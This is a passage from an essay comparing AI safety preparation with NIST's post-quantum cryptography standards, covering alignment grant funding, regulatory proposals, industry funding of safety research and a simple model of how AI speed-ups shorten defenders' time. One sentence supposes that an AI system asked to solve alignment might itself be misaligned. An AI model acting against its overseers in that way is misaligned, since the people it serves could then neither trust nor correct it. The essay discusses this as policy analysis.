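NIST's call was influential because engineers around the world already used its standards and US agencies had to follow them. In 2026 AI safety has government institutes, research grants and many proposals, but no organization with the role NIST has in cryptography.

The Alignment Project shows how much interest a public call can attract. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, funding about one applicant in thirteen. The project's funding had grown from over £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to £27 million by the time the grants were announced. Even after inflation, £27 million is several times what the EU gave the two post-quantum projects of 2015. In the UK government's launch announcement, the institute's chief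 scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had still called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time".

But the institute was choosing research to fund, while NIST was choosing algorithms for people to use. Successful applicants get £50,000 to £1 million, usually with computing time and expert advice. No company has to adopt the results. The programme may also be hard to sustain. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round, which the institute planned to open in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

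Regulators would also need agreed ways to measure whether an AI system is safe. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework. OpenAI explained in detail how federal rules would override other laws, but wrote far less about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. The institute concluded that most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built", much of it by policymakers. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed government testing similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

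Others want new institutions. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) mentions a call by leading scientists for an international body and a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside the laboratories. A new body could not gain NIST's standing quickly, and even NIST lost much of the public's trust over a single bad standard, Dual EC.

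### Defenders who are not building the threat

Most of the people who designed post-quantum schemes had no stake in quantum computers, whereas AI safety depends heavily on companies that build the most capable AI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also fund it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted roughly 600 technical researchers, 90 of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and commenters thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low.

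This arrangement has advantages. Researchers inside a company can study its strongest models before release and apply a useful result immediately. Outside reviewers, not the companies, assessed the Alignment Project's applications. But an employer can reassign its safety researchers, restrict what they publish or release a model despite their doubts, and outsiders may never learn of it.

Cryptography did not fully meet this condition either. The NSA paid for research on quantum computers while setting the rules for defence against them. But cryptographers depended less on the agency because they could publish a scheme that anyone could install. ML-KEM protects a message whether or not the owner of a quantum computer approves. An AI safety method, by contrast, protects nobody until the developer builds it into the model, and a developer who does so may fall behind less careful rivals. *Preparing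 for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this as a possible race to the bottom, in which even conscientious companies and countries lower their standards to keep up.

### Whether AI can shorten the research

AI might do in months what took the cryptographers ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research most in subjects that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. AI safety researchers do many of their experiments on software, so their field could benefit a good deal, though they would still have to judge the results.

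Evaluating proposals took up much of the post-quantum effort. NIST and outside researchers spent 55 months examining the submissions and found errors even in the winners. AI can help with this work in cryptanalysis because, as AI Frontiers points out, an attack either recovers the key or it doesn't. AI safety has fewer tests with such clear answers, so AI could produce many more proposals than anyone can reliably assess.

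AI also helps attackers. The HAWK signature scheme did not survive an AI-assisted attack in 2026. AI Frontiers reports that researchers also used AI that August in an attack on McEliece's system, and their preliminary estimate of the computation required falls below NIST's security thresholds. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for such attacks. Companies are replacing their cryptography anyway, and the schemes that survive will deserve more confidence. AI safety could benefit in the same way if defenders use AI to attack their own safeguards before attackers do. But Green's argument relies on having alternatives, and AI safety has few.

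Faster research on safety may come with faster progress in AI itself, since a company that can automate one kind of researcher can probably automate the other. Suppose that preparation takes r years of research and i years of institutional work, and that the danger arrives in z years. The defenders finish in time if r + i < z. If AI makes both research and its own progress k times faster, but leaves the institutions as slow as before, the condition becomes

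r/k + i < z/k, or r + ki < z.

The institutional work now counts k times as much. In the cryptographic case, about 16 of the 18 years went into designing and testing, and about 2 into writing and publishing the standards. The table assumes that the danger was originally 20 years away:

| Speed-up (k) | Research | Institutional work | Standards ready after | Danger arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
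| 1 | 16 years | 2 years | 18 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 8 years | 2 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 2 years | 3.6 years | 2 years |

At normal speed the defenders have two years to spare, but with a tenfold speed-up they are more than a year and a half late. The example leaves out the time needed to install the new systems, which would put the defenders further behind. It also assumes that safety research and AI progress accelerate equally. If safety research accelerated more, the defenders could still finish in time, which is a reason to direct AI towards safety work early.

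*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar comparison. If technology advances ten times as fast while people think and negotiate at their usual speed, the effect is like keeping today's pace of progress but being awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

### Which preparations can wait

If AI will soon do some of this work better, having people do it now may be a waste. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of drug discovery. Someone who expects AI to find drugs much faster in a few years gains little by paying people to search for them today.

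The paper answers people who would prepare only for alignment and leave every other problem to an aligned superintelligence. Its reasons for not waiting also help to sort the work within AI safety, although that extends the original argument:

- **The problem comes first.** People may need a solution before AI is capable enough, or trustworthy enough, to provide it. Alignment is the clearest case, since nobody can safely leave it to a system that might itself be misaligned.
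- **The work takes a fixed amount of time.** Treaties, new institutions and the training of officials can take years, and AI may not shorten them much.
- **The opportunity disappears.** Rivals may agree to share power while neither knows who will win. If each prefers a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of everything, both gain from a deal now, but the eventual winner would have no reason to sign one later.

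By these standards, human researchers could leave AI agents some of the search for better ways to address well-measured failures, since the agents could check each idea against the measurements. The researchers have more reason to work on failures that nobody can yet measure. Once they have a reliable test, AI agents can use it. The paper recommends preparing data and well-defined questions for the same reason. Even a few months' head start could matter a great deal when progress is very fast.

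Building a testing body and training its reviewers should not wait either. NIST published its criteria before it had seen any submissions, when no team could know which rules would favour its own scheme. Governments could still set the tests for advanced AI under similar conditions, but companies already have models to protect, and each year they will know better which tests those models would fail.
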